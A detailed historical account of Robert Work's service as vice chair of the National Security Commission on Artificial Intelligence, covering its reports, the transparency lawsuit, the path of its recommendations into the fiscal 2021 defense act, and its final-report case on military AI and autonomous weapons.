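# Robert Work as vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

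## How the commission began and what its 2019 interim report said

Robert O. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) from 2019 to 2021. Congress created the commission in 2018 as an independent body of 15 members to advise lawmakers and the president on how the United States should develop and use AI for national security. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The commission published an interim report in November 2019, further recommendations in quarterly memos during 2020, and a final report in March 2021. The commission closed that October. Because those documents record what all 15 members could agree on, Work's own views are easier to find in his briefings and testimony.

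### The founding statute

Congress created the commission in section 1051 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2019. The House passed the final text 359 to 54 and the Senate 87 to 10, and President Donald Trump signed it on August 13, 2018. According to the American Institute of Physics, the key lawmaker behind the provision was Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican who chaired the House Armed Services subcommittee on emerging threats.

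A defense act sets policy and authorizes spending, but it does not supply the money. The bill summary in Bill Sponsor's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018) says that budget authority comes from later appropriations laws. Congress can therefore write any of the commission's proposals into a defense act and still leave it unfunded. The commission itself had a small budget of $10 million, drawn from money that Congress had appropriated to the Pentagon.

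The preface to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Interim Report* (2019) lists the subjects Congress wanted the commission to cover, from national competitiveness, research investment and the workforce to data standards, ethics and the risks of military use. Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described the remaining terms in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a ruling in a lawsuit over the commission's records. The act called for three public reports to the president and Congress, with a classified annex allowed. The first two came late. The act set the commission to end in October 2020, but Congress later extended it by a year.

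The secretary of defense appointed two members and the secretary of commerce one. The chairs and ranking members (the senior members from the minority party) of six congressional committees appointed the other 12. The committees were armed services and intelligence in each chamber, House Energy and Commerce, and Senate Commerce. They came closest to overseeing the commission, and the two armed services committees mattered most because they write the defense act. The table below combines the commission's list of nominators with the positions that EPIC, the privacy group that filed the lawsuit, recorded for most members in December 2019.

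| Commissioner | Position | Named by |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt (chair) | Former chief executive, Google | Mac Thornberry (R), House Armed Services |
| Robert Work (vice chair) | Former deputy secretary of defense | Jack Reed (D), Senate Armed Services |
| Safra Catz | Chief executive, Oracle | Devin Nunes (R), House Intelligence |
| Steve Chien | AI group supervisor, Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Adam Schiff (D), House Intelligence |
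| Mignon Clyburn | Former member, Federal Communications Commission | Frank Pallone (D), House Energy and Commerce |
| Chris Darby | Chief executive, In-Q-Tel | Mark Warner (D), Senate Intelligence |
| Ken Ford | Chief executive, Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition | Senate Commerce Committee |
| José-Marie Griffiths | President, Dakota State University | John Thune (R), Senate Commerce |
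| Eric Horvitz | Director, Microsoft Research Labs | Adam Smith (D), House Armed Services |
| Andy Jassy | Chief executive, Amazon Web Services | Greg Walden (R), House Energy and Commerce |
| Gilman Louie | Partner, Alsop Louie Partners | Wilbur Ross, secretary of commerce |
| William Mark | Division director, SRI International | James Mattis, secretary of defense |
| Jason Matheny | Director, Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Richard Burr (R), Senate Intelligence |
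| Katharina McFarland | Consultant; former Pentagon acquisition chief | James Inhofe (R), Senate Armed Services |
| Andrew Moore | Head of Google Cloud AI | James Mattis, secretary of defense |

The statute placed the commission "in the executive branch", although members of Congress chose most of its members. In *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, Trump (2018) welcomed the commission but held that the separation of powers kept it out of the executive branch, and said the administration would treat it as a separate entity. The question later came up again in court.

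### Work and Schmidt

Work, a retired Marine colonel, was deputy secretary of defense, the Pentagon's second-ranking official, from 2014 through the first months of the Trump administration in 2017. In that post he led the Third Offset Strategy, an attempt to regain a military edge over China and Russia through AI, autonomous systems and closer teamwork between people and machines. In April 2017 he set up Project Maven, which used AI to pick out and track objects in surveillance video so that analysts did not have to watch screens for hours. Jack Reed, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, nominated Work to the commission.

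The vice chairmanship gave Work more of a public platform than formal power. He signed the interim report's opening letter with Schmidt, briefed reporters beside him and explained how the commission meant to deal with Congress. Formal responsibility seems to have rested with others, since the officials EPIC named when it sued over closed meetings were Schmidt and the executive director, Ylli Bajraktari. The commission itself was only advisory, with no power to issue subpoenas or bind any agency.

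Work knew the Defense Department as a customer for technology. Schmidt had run a company at the front of AI research, while Work had tried to get that kind of technology into a department whose buying rules suited ships and aircraft. He had also seen, from the government's side, the relationship fail when Google, which had worked on Maven, decided in 2018 not to renew the contract after its employees protested. The interim report discusses both the department's slow buying and companies' reluctance to sell to it. Its history of military technology also follows the Third Offset closely. In that history, battlefield nuclear weapons were the first offset to Soviet numbers, guided weapons and stealth were the second, and AI is "key to the next technological leap". It is reasonable to see Work's influence there, although all 15 members put their names to the text.

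### The interim report of November 4, 2019

The commissioners called their findings preliminary and declined to rank investments or attach dollar figures to them. Their main judgment was that the United States was strong in AI but its government used it poorly. American universities led the field, and around 80 percent of foreign students who earned computer science doctorates in the United States stayed there. The country also had more than 2,000 AI startups, twice as many as its nearest competitor. But the Pentagon's AI work, by one estimate over 600 active projects, consisted largely of isolated experiments that never became established programs.

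The commissioners worried more about how fast China was advancing than about where it stood. Its research and development spending had grown thirtyfold between 1991 and 2015 and was on course to pass the American total within ten years. One study they cited expected Chinese researchers to overtake Americans in the most-cited 1 percent of AI papers by 2025. If such trends continued, they wrote, the United States could lose its place as the main base for AI research within a decade. However, a thirtyfold rise from a low base is weak evidence of who is ahead. The commissioners were more careful about the common claim that China's huge stores of data would decide the contest. They thought this advantage might be overstated, because data about Chinese shoppers is useful mainly for AI systems that serve those shoppers.

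They then set out seven principles on which all of them agreed:

1. Global leadership in AI is a national security priority.
2. Adopting AI for defense and security is urgent.
3. Companies and government share responsibility for the country's security.
4. People remain essential, so the country must train its own talent and attract foreigners.
5. Measures against foreign threats must preserve free inquiry and free enterprise.
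6. Ethics and strategic necessity are compatible.
7. American use of AI must reflect American values, including the rule of law.

Most of these are so general that they are hard to dispute, but the sixth makes a substantive argument. The commissioners observed that security officials and AI ethicists both want safe and reliable systems. They concluded that inaction raises as many ethical problems as deployment, since better AI might protect soldiers and spare civilians. That argument holds only if AI can be fielded both quickly and safely. Elsewhere in the report, the commissioners conceded a tension between speed and safety, and favored fielding systems early and improving them in use. They also acknowledged that some technologists and ethicists wanted the United States to slow down or give up military AI altogether, a disagreement about goals that a shared wish for reliability cannot settle.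 They reserved judgment on autonomous weapons until the final report.

The practical part of the report has five "lines of effort", the first of which was to invest in research. The administration's fiscal 2020 budget requested $973 million for AI research outside defense, and core funding was set to grow by less than 2 percent. The same budget proposed cutting total federal R&D by 5 percent. Federal money for computer science had risen 12.7 percent in five years, while tenure-track positions in the field had grown by 118 percent. The National Science Foundation, which manages 85 percent of federal funding for academic computer science, would have needed to double its budget for basic AI research just to support the best proposals it received. The commissioners wanted AI funding several times higher but gave no target. They pointed to a $2 billion, five-year program at DARPA, the Pentagon's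 advanced research agency, as a step in the right direction.

The report is most concrete about its second line of effort, applying AI to national security missions. A team might build an application in two weeks, then wait more than six months for permission to share the necessary data, another six months to a year for approval to run it on an existing network, and several more months for software updates. Officials told the commission that the delays came from rules and process, and hardly ever from the technology. The commissioners called for leadership from the top, with the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the Pentagon office then charged with getting AI applications into use, connecting the scattered projects. This is recognizably a deputy secretary's diagnosis, and it explains why the commission later put so much effort into the question of who should be in charge.

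The third line of effort was training and recruiting talent. The commissioners found that agencies already had most of the hiring powers they needed but failed to use them. They suggested that the military services treat coding like a foreign language, with proficiency tests and extra pay.

The fourth line of effort was to protect American technology. The commissioners favored export controls on the machines that make advanced chips, because firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands made up about 90 percent of that industry. They insisted that the three countries act together, because American controls alone would hurt American companies and barely slow anyone else. They doubted that lists of banned items would work for AI software, which is easy to copy and often public, and preferred to consider who would use a product and for what.

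The last line of effort, cooperation abroad, began with the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The commissioners were also considering whether to seek an agreement with rivals China and Russia not to let AI authorize a nuclear launch, even if nobody could fully verify compliance.

### How Work presented it

Work and Schmidt briefed reporters on the day of release. The final report was not due until March 2021, so its proposals might have had to wait for the fiscal 2023 budget. Work told Defense News that rather than hold everything for the final report, the commission would send recommendations to Congress as commissioners agreed on them, because Congress was "our primary customer". Stefanik had asked for this. The commitment was probably the most consequential thing Work said that day, since it led to the quarterly memos.

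Reporters also asked who was winning. Schmidt, quoted in FedScoop's *China's lead on some aspects of AI doesn't mean it's ahead 'overall'*, said that China was ahead in facial recognition surveillance and financial technology but that invention remained in the West. Work was more guarded, saying, "We tried not to have a scorecard." He said the commission aimed to lay out what would let America win "regardless of who the competitor is".

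In the interim report, the commissioners named no overall leader in AI, but they called China the United States' most serious strategic competitor and gave it its own section. They listed five worrying trends, in research, commerce, civilian-military ties, military modernization and talent, all of which involved China. They wrote, "We are in a strategic competition. AI will be at the center."

Work went further at the same briefing, calling it "a competition between authoritarian regimes and democratic governments" whose technologies reflect their values. But the commission counted at least 74 countries besides China that used AI for surveillance, many of them liberal democracies. Work's description therefore fits what democracies ought to do with AI better than what they were doing.

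Work resisted calls from some in Washington to cut Chinese researchers off from American AI entirely. He said the commission would try to "thread the needle" by taking the security concern seriously without shutting the researchers out. Schmidt said more bluntly that losing them would hurt the United States.

Defense specialists welcomed the competitive framing. *Artificial Intel* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), praised the commissioners' "clear-eyed recognition" of a contest with Russia and China. Work had led CNAS, a think tank, before becoming deputy secretary, so its praise is weak evidence of what outsiders thought of the report.

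### Objections to the members and the closed doors

Thornberry, a Republican, had nominated Schmidt, and the congressional seats were split evenly between the parties. Even so, an early complaint was that Democrats were leading the commission. The Washington Times (2019) reported this after the first meeting, on March 11, 2019, citing Schmidt's history as a major donor to Barack Obama and Work's service in the Obama administration.

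The concern about commercial interests is stronger. Executives of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle were among the members, as Inside Defense noted when Congress and the administration filled the seats. These companies sold to the government or hoped to. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle had bid for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, which the department awarded to Microsoft ten days before the interim report came out. In that report, the commissioners urged agencies to buy proven commercial AI, form partnerships for cloud computing and bring more leading AI firms into defense work. This may have been good advice, but several commissioners' employers stood to gain from it.

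Work joined the board of Raytheon, one of the largest US defense contractors, in August 2017, the month after he left the Pentagon, and was still a director when the interim report appeared. Raytheon makes missile defenses, and the report names missile defense as a mission where the speed of AI would help. This connection is a reason to be careful with Work's case for fielding military AI faster, though it does not show that Raytheon influenced the report.

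There are decent answers to concerns about the commissioners' industry ties. Most of the expertise was in industry, as the commissioners themselves said, and a panel without it might have produced worse advice. Members were federal employees under the statute, and EPIC's records show that Schmidt filed a 38-page ethics disclosure. Many of the proposals, such as more money for university research, favored no particular vendor. Still, disclosure to an ethics office does not let the public see who argued for what. One set of emails that EPIC obtained concerned a footnote in the interim report that sharply criticized the European Union's data protection law. The commission had blacked out the correspondents' names, so outsiders could not tell whether anyone with a commercial stake in that law had influenced the footnote.

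The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked the Pentagon for the commission's records in February 2019 and asked the commission itself in September. It sued later that month. By then, according to its complaint, the commission had held at least 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings, all closed to the public. Judge McFadden refused an emergency order in October, but on December 3 he ruled that the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request an agency's documents, applied to the commission. Government lawyers had argued that a purely advisory body lacked the independent authority of an agency. McFadden relied on the plain words of the statute. Congress had called the commission an establishment in the executive branch, wording that Trump had declined to accept, and the Freedom of Information Act covers such establishments. Congress had also expressly exempted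 a separate commission on cyberspace in the same defense act.

After this defeat, the government argued that if the commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee, which must announce its meetings and open them to the public. McFadden, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, rejected that argument too in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He reasoned that the commission could obey the laws for both, since the one for agencies concerns existing documents and the one for advisory committees concerns future meetings. He dismissed some of EPIC's claims on other grounds but ordered the commission to give notice of its meetings, open them and publish its records.

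The commission complied, and the two sides settled in July 2021, as EPIC (2021) announced. In its own later account, the commission named transparency as one of the two principles that had guided its operations. That description fits roughly its last year much better than its first. All five of its full meetings up to January 2020 were closed, including the one held eleven days before Work and Schmidt presented the interim report.

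## The 2020 recommendations and the defense act for fiscal 2021

The commission sent Congress and the executive branch memos of recommendations in March, July and October 2020. The March memo came out while the armed services committees were still drafting the defense act for fiscal 2021. Several of its proposals became law on January 1, 2021, two months before the final report.

### Why the commission did not wait, and what it proposed

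In the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), the commissioners wrote that withholding their ideas for another year would not serve the national interest. They cited the pace of AI development, the geopolitical situation, and the fact that Congress would settle that year's budget and defense policy whether or not the commission had finished its work. In *Joint Written Testimony*, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2020) said they had coordinated the plan with both armed services committees.

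Work had also become less guarded about China. In November 2019 he had declined to say whether China or the United States was ahead. In Brookings' *Reorienting National Security for the AI Era* (2020), the transcript of a July 29 webinar, he called China "our technological peer" and recommended that the United States compete as if it were losing.

Work told the Brookings audience that the March memo held 43 recommendations and targeted "low hanging fruit". The commissioners' largest request was for Congress to double federal spending on AI research outside defense to $2 billion in fiscal 2021, with $450 million of the increase going to the National Science Foundation and $300 million to the Energy Department. They specified that this had to be new money, since agencies could otherwise relabel existing projects as AI. They also proposed a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing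 power and government data for researchers without big companies' resources. A task force would plan it within 180 days, and a five-year pilot would follow, with $25 million in the first year. For the Pentagon, they proposed creating a steering committee of senior officials and moving the JAIC higher in the hierarchy. The memo also listed many changes to hiring and training.

The July memo added 35 recommendations, in which Work said the commission "started to talk about bigger ideas". The commissioners proposed a US Digital Service Academy, a university whose graduates would owe the government five years as civil servants. They also proposed a National Reserve Digital Corps of civilians who would work for the government 38 days a year. They asked the Pentagon to write a classified technology annex to the National Defense Strategy and to bring AI into its exercises. Work kept to the interim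 report's preference for restricting exports of hardware over software. He also wanted faster investment screening for the closest intelligence allies, who had to go through the same process as everyone else.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020), published in October, contains 66 more recommendations. Its main proposal was a technology council in the White House, with an adviser to lead a national strategy covering AI and related fields such as biotechnology and quantum computing. The commissioners also wanted a dedicated Pentagon fund for promising AI projects that had left the laboratory but had no program to pay for them. Without that fund, they argued, a project could be abandoned before anyone had tried it in realistic conditions.

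The March memo had the most effect on the fiscal 2021 act, largely because of its timing. The commissioners voted on the July recommendations on July 20, and within three days both the House and the Senate had passed their versions of the defense bill. The October memo included draft legislative language, but by then the two chambers were reconciling their versions, and a proposal that was in neither bill had little chance.

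### The hearing of September 17, 2020

Work, Schmidt and two other commissioners, Mignon Clyburn and José-Marie Griffiths, testified before the House Armed Services subcommittee that covered emerging threats. Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, chaired it, and Stefanik was its senior Republican. The hearing came early enough for the commissioners to tell Congress which clauses to keep. The transcript is in the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021).

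Schmidt made the general case for American leadership, and Work took the pending bill. He said that the commission had published "over 80 recommendations" since its interim report. (His own figures from July add up to 78, so the commission's counting was a little loose.) He then went through five areas in which the House and Senate bills reflected the commission's work:

- research and development, where he singled out the research resource as a remedy for a split between "haves" in industry and "have-nots" in universities
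- the organization of the Defense Department
- microelectronics
- ethical and responsible use
- the government's AI workforce

He was brief on the last two, deferring to Schmidt's remarks on ethics and leaving the workforce to Griffiths and Clyburn. Work was speaking for the commission in these answers, but when Stefanik asked how to get data to the people building AI systems, he drew on his own experience with Project Maven. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan had told him that the project could not go ahead because the video needed to train the algorithms was classified Secret. Work asked what would happen if they declassified it, and learned that doing so was easy and gave away nothing of value. He concluded that the JAIC and the Pentagon's chief data officer should have the power to declassify data for AI themselves.

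Langevin later asked each witness to name the most consequential recommendations that Congress had not yet acted on. Schmidt and Griffiths chose the workforce, and Clyburn chose investment. Work put the workforce first and called the research resource, together with more research money, "a close second". He placed microelectronics and cooperation with allies after those, but described all four as very close together.

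This ranking is a bit odd as an answer to Langevin's question, since both bills already had clauses on the workforce and microelectronics, and the House bill had one on the research resource. It probably reflects what Work feared those clauses would leave undone. It also fits poorly with the rest of his testimony, which was mostly about who should report to whom. Griffiths had told the subcommittee that when organizations fail to adopt AI, the cause is almost always a shortage of qualified engineers and of leaders who know enough to set priorities. If that is right, moving an office up the organization chart will not do much by itself. Work would presumably reply that only people at the top can fix the hiring.

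### The JAIC's reporting line

The JAIC's director reported to the Pentagon's chief information officer, Dana Deasy. The commissioners thought this was too low for an office meant to spread AI through the armed forces. They wanted the director to report to the secretary of defense, who could delegate oversight to the deputy secretary.

Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former Pentagon colleague of Work's, said that commissions come and go while the department's incentives continue to obstruct new technology. She asked him what structural change would make a real difference. Work answered that the military services should experiment freely, but that a transformation on this scale needed "a strong top-down push". He would have the chief information officer handle the digital foundations, such as cloud computing and the data strategy, while the JAIC concentrated on applications. The services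 would know that the secretary or deputy secretary directly backed the JAIC.

Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, then asked why the secretary had not made this change, since he could do so at any time, and why the Senate should accept the House's attempt to force it.

Work's candid reply did not especially help his case. He praised Deasy and said that the JAIC was starting to hit its stride and that the department was happy with its progress, "as they should be". He explained that the commission was thinking about what the JAIC would need "over time". Houlahan noticed that he had also called the change the fastest way to transform the department, and she asked which it was. Work said that the sooner it happened, the better.

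He gave no example of an application that the existing arrangement had delayed. The best evidence for his view is the Maven story, in which a problem that had stopped a project was resolved once it reached the deputy secretary. But Shanahan got it there without any law about reporting lines. The deputy secretary's interest in AI was what mattered, and Congress cannot legislate that. A statutory reporting line does help the JAIC's director get a hearing from a deputy who cares less. Schmidt added that some people had not wanted the JAIC at all two or three years earlier, and that it had taken pressure from the secretary to create it.

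The House had already acted. In June, as his subcommittee worked on its part of the bill, Langevin told colleagues that it was raising responsibility for the JAIC to the deputy secretary "in line with the recommendations" of the commission (Breaking Defense, 2020). The change became section 217 of the House bill.

It survived into the final act as section 232, with a time limit. The enacted text, in AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021), part of a database of AI laws and policies, requires the director to report to the deputy secretary "without intervening authority" for two years. After that the arrangement continues only if the deputy secretary decides that it should and notifies Congress at least 30 days before the two years run out. A deputy secretary who lost interest could therefore end the requirement by doing nothing. (In the event, the Pentagon folded the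 JAIC into a new office in 2022.)

Section 232 also required the secretary to issue regulations giving the director access to the services' data and models. This addressed part of the problem Work had described to Stefanik, though the section gave no power to declassify anything. The act also gave the JAIC authority to buy technology, as FedScoop reported in *Nearing passage, the NDAA is full of AI and cyber policy changes*. This authority may have mattered as much as the reporting line, because an office that cannot sign contracts depends on others even if it reports to a senior official.

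The commissioners also made a smaller proposal, that a three-star general or admiral with operational experience continue to lead the JAIC. The Senate committee took this up in the report accompanying its bill, but not in the bill itself. *FY2021 National Defense Authorization Act* (Towell, 2021), a Congressional Research Service guide, explains that instructions in such reports are not legally binding.

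### The steering committee

Work had told Slotkin that the steering committee was the other half of the top-down push. In his comparison, the JAIC would tend the trees while the committee looked at the forest and worked out how to combine new technologies for military advantage. The commission's plan gave the committee three chairs: the deputy secretary of defense; the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who is the country's second-ranking military officer; and the principal deputy to the director of national intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies.

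The third chair was central to the design. Schmidt and colleagues argued that the Pentagon should plan its weapons and other capabilities with a good understanding of what rivals were developing, and that the intelligence agencies should invest accordingly. Section 241 of the House bill created a steering committee but left out the intelligence agencies. The commissioners objected in their written testimony and asked Congress to include them.

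Section 236 of the final act instead limits the committee's membership to Pentagon officials. It includes the undersecretary of defense for intelligence, who works for the secretary of defense and so could not commit the other agencies. The section says that the secretary "may" establish the committee, so the Pentagon was free not to, and the authority was due to expire in October 2024. Congress had formally adopted one of the commission's recommendations, but the secretary could have convened such a group without the act.

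Work asked Congress for the joint version again in March 2021, when he and three other commissioners presented the final report to two House subcommittees (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021, *Joint Written Testimony*). Congress added the intelligence official as a chair in the next defense act but left the committee optional, according to AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 216*.

### The other proposals, from memo to law

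The footnotes to the September testimony match the commission's proposals to numbered clauses in the two bills. The table traces the main proposals from the bills to the act.

| Proposal | Clauses in the pending bills | What Congress enacted |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource | House section 5107: a task force to plan it | A planning task force |
| Microelectronics strategy | House section 247 and Senate section 807 | An interagency panel to write a national research strategy |
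| Ethics self-assessment | House section 248, for the Pentagon only | Section 235, for the Pentagon only, covering the AI it acquires |
| Hiring | House sections 242 to 244: AI training for personnel staff, unclassified workspaces for recruits awaiting clearance, and a trial of work portfolios in place of résumés | Training for personnel staff and the portfolio trial, among other measures |
| Aptitude testing | Senate section 239: a version of the commission's proposal | An additional test of computational thinking for recruits |

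Congress was more willing to order plans, trials and assessments than to commit to anything expensive. The clearest example is the research resource, for which the commission had requested a task force and a funded pilot. Congress approved only the task force.

Congress also tended to confine the commission's ideas to the Pentagon. The commissioners wanted the ethics self-assessment to cover the intelligence agencies, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI too. They also wanted several civilian departments to be able to hire university faculty part-time, but both bills allowed this only for defense. The likely reason is that the commission had chosen to work through the armed services committees, which have the most freedom to legislate for the department they oversee. When Langevin asked which other committees the commission was dealing with, Schmidt replied that the two armed services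 committees controlled this area. Work added that the commission was also talking to the intelligence committees and to those that oversee the federal workforce, and his written answer afterward named about a dozen more. Even so, the commission had by far its strongest support on the armed services committees, and its results in 2020 reflect that.

The bills did not include the two boldest workforce proposals, the academy and the reserve corps. At the hearing, Clyburn was still asking members to write legislation for both, and the exchange about the corps suggests that it was not ready. Houlahan, who had gone through college on a military scholarship, could not tell whether the corps was for students who would repay their tuition through service or for professionals with other jobs. Work had described it at Brookings as a program for new graduates with a five-year commitment, but Schmidt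 told Houlahan, "It is a reservist model."

The House approved the final bill on December 8 by 335 to 78, and the Senate followed three days later. Trump vetoed it on December 23. He objected, among other things, that it renamed bases that honored Confederate officers, limited troop withdrawals from abroad, and left out a change he wanted to the law on internet companies' liability. Towell records that the House overrode the veto on December 28 and the Senate on January 1. The AI provisions seem to have played no part in the dispute, and they benefited from being in a bill that Congress was determined to pass.

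### Who deserves the credit

Langevin and Stefanik both spoke of 11 provisions from the commission in the House bill. The House Armed Services Committee's *Conference Report Summary for the Fiscal Year 2021 National Defense Authorization Act* puts the number in the final act at 13. Some of the increase may have come from Senate clauses such as the aptitude test.

Both counts cover only the package based on the March memo, so they omit anything Congress took from later recommendations. Dividing 13 by the memo's 43 recommendations would not give a success rate either, since many of the 43 were addressed to the executive branch and one recommendation could become several clauses. A count also gives a training course for personnel staff the same weight as a new chain of command. For comparison, Langevin told the House that the same bill contained 27 recommendations from the Cyberspace Solarium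 Commission, a similar body on cybersecurity. He was a member of that commission, which may have helped its recommendations get into the bill.

The commission's claim to credit is strongest for the JAIC provision. It proposed the change in March, Langevin cited the commission when his subcommittee adopted the proposal in June, and the Pentagon had shown no sign of making the change on its own. The commission still needed Langevin and Stefanik to get the clause into the bill.

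The claim is much weaker for federal support for semiconductor manufacturing, the most expensive idea in the act. That proposal came not from the commission but from the CHIPS for America Act, which members of Congress had introduced as separate bills in both chambers. The commission endorsed it in the July memo, and Schmidt and colleagues urged Congress to fund it fully, which may have helped.

The same law included the National AI Initiative Act, which set up federal coordination of AI research and also had other backers. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition Letter Advocating for Federal Investment in AI R&D* (2020), a group of organizations urged the leaders of the House committee to include the act, three days before the commissioners testified. That part of the House bill also contained the commission's own proposal for a research resource task force, which was thus attached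 to a measure that others were already promoting.

Work's personal contribution is harder to identify. During the final debate, Adam Smith, the chairman of the House committee, said that the bill implemented a number of provisions from a group "led by Eric Schmidt and Bob Work", though he called it a defense policy board, according to the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 6395* (2020). Griffiths chaired the workforce group that produced most of the 11 House provisions, and Schmidt credited Eric Horvitz of Microsoft with much of the initial work on ethics. Two proposals can be traced more directly to Work. Schmidt said that the reserve corps was Work's answer to the academy and that Work had named the corps. Work told Slotkin that the steering committee was modeled on the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel, a Pentagon group from his time as deputy secretary. Congress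 left the reserve corps out of the act and made the steering committee optional.

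## The 2021 final report and Work's case for military AI under human control

The commission published its final report on March 1, 2021. In it, the commissioners ranked investments and named sums, both of which they had declined to do in 2019. Schmidt and Work wrote in the opening *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that America "is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era".

The report is about 750 pages long. Part I covers defense, intelligence and the government's use of AI, and Part II covers the wider technology competition with China. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* calls for a White House technology council led by the vice president, $32 billion a year for AI research outside defense by 2026, and a chip industry at least two generations ahead of China's. The commissioners also renewed their proposals for the digital academy and the reserve corps, which Congress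 had left out of the defense act for fiscal 2021.

### What Work told Congress about defense

Work presented the defense chapters on March 12 at a joint hearing of a House Armed Services subcommittee and a House Oversight subcommittee. The transcript is in the House Armed Services Committee's *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Work said the commission feared that US forces would lose their technical edge within a decade unless they adopted AI faster across all their missions.

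Work cited the intelligence record as evidence, which members of Congress could read in a classified annex but the public cannot check. He said that parts of it had surprised even him. In open session, Schmidt told Mike Rogers, the armed services committee's senior Republican, that the United States was still slightly ahead of China in AI but could lose its lead within a few years. Schmidt's claim differs from Work's, because a country can lead in AI research while its military is slow to use the results. The commission had been complaining about this slow adoption since 2019.

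The goal was for the military to be "AI-ready by 2025". Work said this meant having the foundation in place for widespread use of AI. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* defined it as giving troops basic digital literacy and access to the infrastructure and software needed to use AI in training, exercises and operations. The goal was therefore less ambitious than it sounds, since a force could be AI-ready and still have few AI systems in the field. It was also hard to measure, and the commissioners left it to the Pentagon to set its own performance goals by the end of 2021.

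Stefanik pointed out that the digital academy would need up to seven years to graduate its first class, too late to help meet the 2025 goal. Work answered that the department already employed many good young coders who only wanted a chance to join a software team. If the services identified and tracked them, he said, the military could reach the goal before the academy graduated anyone.

Work listed four requirements for reaching that goal. He put the most emphasis on leadership from the top, including the joint steering committee that Congress had weakened the year before. He also wanted the undersecretary for research and engineering to co-chair the council that approves the military's requirements for new weapons, so that someone who understood the technology would have a say in what the services asked for.

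The next requirement was shared resources, above all a common set of cloud computing, data, software and trained models that any part of the department could build on. Work wanted the JAIC to use these to get applications into the field, and to leave basic research to others. To speed up adoption, he also asked for the dedicated fund that the commission had proposed in October 2020 and for teams of AI developers at the regional and specialist military commands. He and Schmidt had visited Special Operations Command, where the commander had made AI a personal mission, and Work said the results were remarkable. His last requirement was that allies adopt compatible systems.

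Langevin asked, as he had in September, which of the recommendations Congress had not acted on mattered most. Work named the steering committee and the co-chair, the shared digital infrastructure with the JAIC as its accelerator, and the teams at the commands. In September he had put the workforce first, but this time he did not mention the shortage of talent, which the commissioners called the greatest obstacle to the 2025 goal.

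The commission also wanted the Pentagon to spend $8 billion a year on AI research and development by 2025. Spending was then about $1.5 billion, according to Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021). Work called $8 billion "totally appropriate" for a department whose research budget was the largest in its history, but he did not say what should be cut to pay for it. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Schmidt that question in writing. Schmidt replied that the report named no particular weapons to retire, but recommended that the Pentagon get rid of any system if equipping it with AI, or making it compatible with AI, would cost too much or work too badly.

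### Systems warfare and commanders' trust

Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked Work what would happen to the military's big weapons platforms, and to the jobs they support in members' districts, if AI became central to defense. Work said the report did not address this specifically. He then gave his own account of the change, which he called a shift into "systems warfare".

Work said that America's adversaries now openly planned to win by having a better overall system of sensors, communications, commanders and weapons working together, whereas militaries traditionally compared ships with ships and aircraft with aircraft. AI would make such a system faster. A sensor with AI could sort what it collects and pass on only the useful part, which would keep the networks from clogging. Another application could help commanders decide what to do with the information. He suggested giving each part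 of the system to a team drawn from different specialties, which would look for where AI would bring the largest return.

This is a more useful picture of military AI than a race to build one decisive weapon, and it explains why Work cared so much about networks and data. It only partly answers Welch, because even if the value lies in the connections, someone still has to decide which platforms are worth connecting.

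Welch said that none of this would happen unless defense leaders had confidence in the new direction. Work replied, "Amen, sir. It all starts with trust." He said adoption would speed up once the department had demonstrated enough applications for commanders to trust them.

NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* makes a similar point but adds, as Work did not, that people trust machines too much as well as too little. A commander who has watched a system succeed fifty times may stop checking it just before it meets conditions that nobody tested. Adoption figures would not distinguish this excessive trust from justified trust.

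The following month Work made a suggestion that might help with this. According to USNI News' *Artificial Intelligence Advocate Could Help Commanders in Battle* (2021), he proposed that commanders have an AI adviser, much as they have military lawyers. The adviser would explain the implications of a decision, possibly including the choice of targets, and raise concerns about harm to civilians.

### The argument for autonomous weapons

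An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. On January 26, 2021, the commission finished two days of public discussion of its draft report, which opposed a ban on such weapons. Dastin and Dave (2021), in *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*, reported that Work expected autonomous weapons to make fewer mistakes than people in battle, and so to reduce casualties from mistaken identity. He said it was "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis."

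The argument starts from the fact that soldiers often kill civilians because they mistake them for legitimate targets. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the final report's chapter on the subject, cites a study of the war in Afghanistan which found that misidentified targets accounted for about half of the incidents in which US forces caused civilian casualties. Software might come to identify targets more accurately than people do. If so, refusing to develop it would lead to avoidable deaths, so the United States should at least find out whether it can. A human commander would still authorize the attack, weigh the military gain against the likely harm to civilians, and be responsible for the result.

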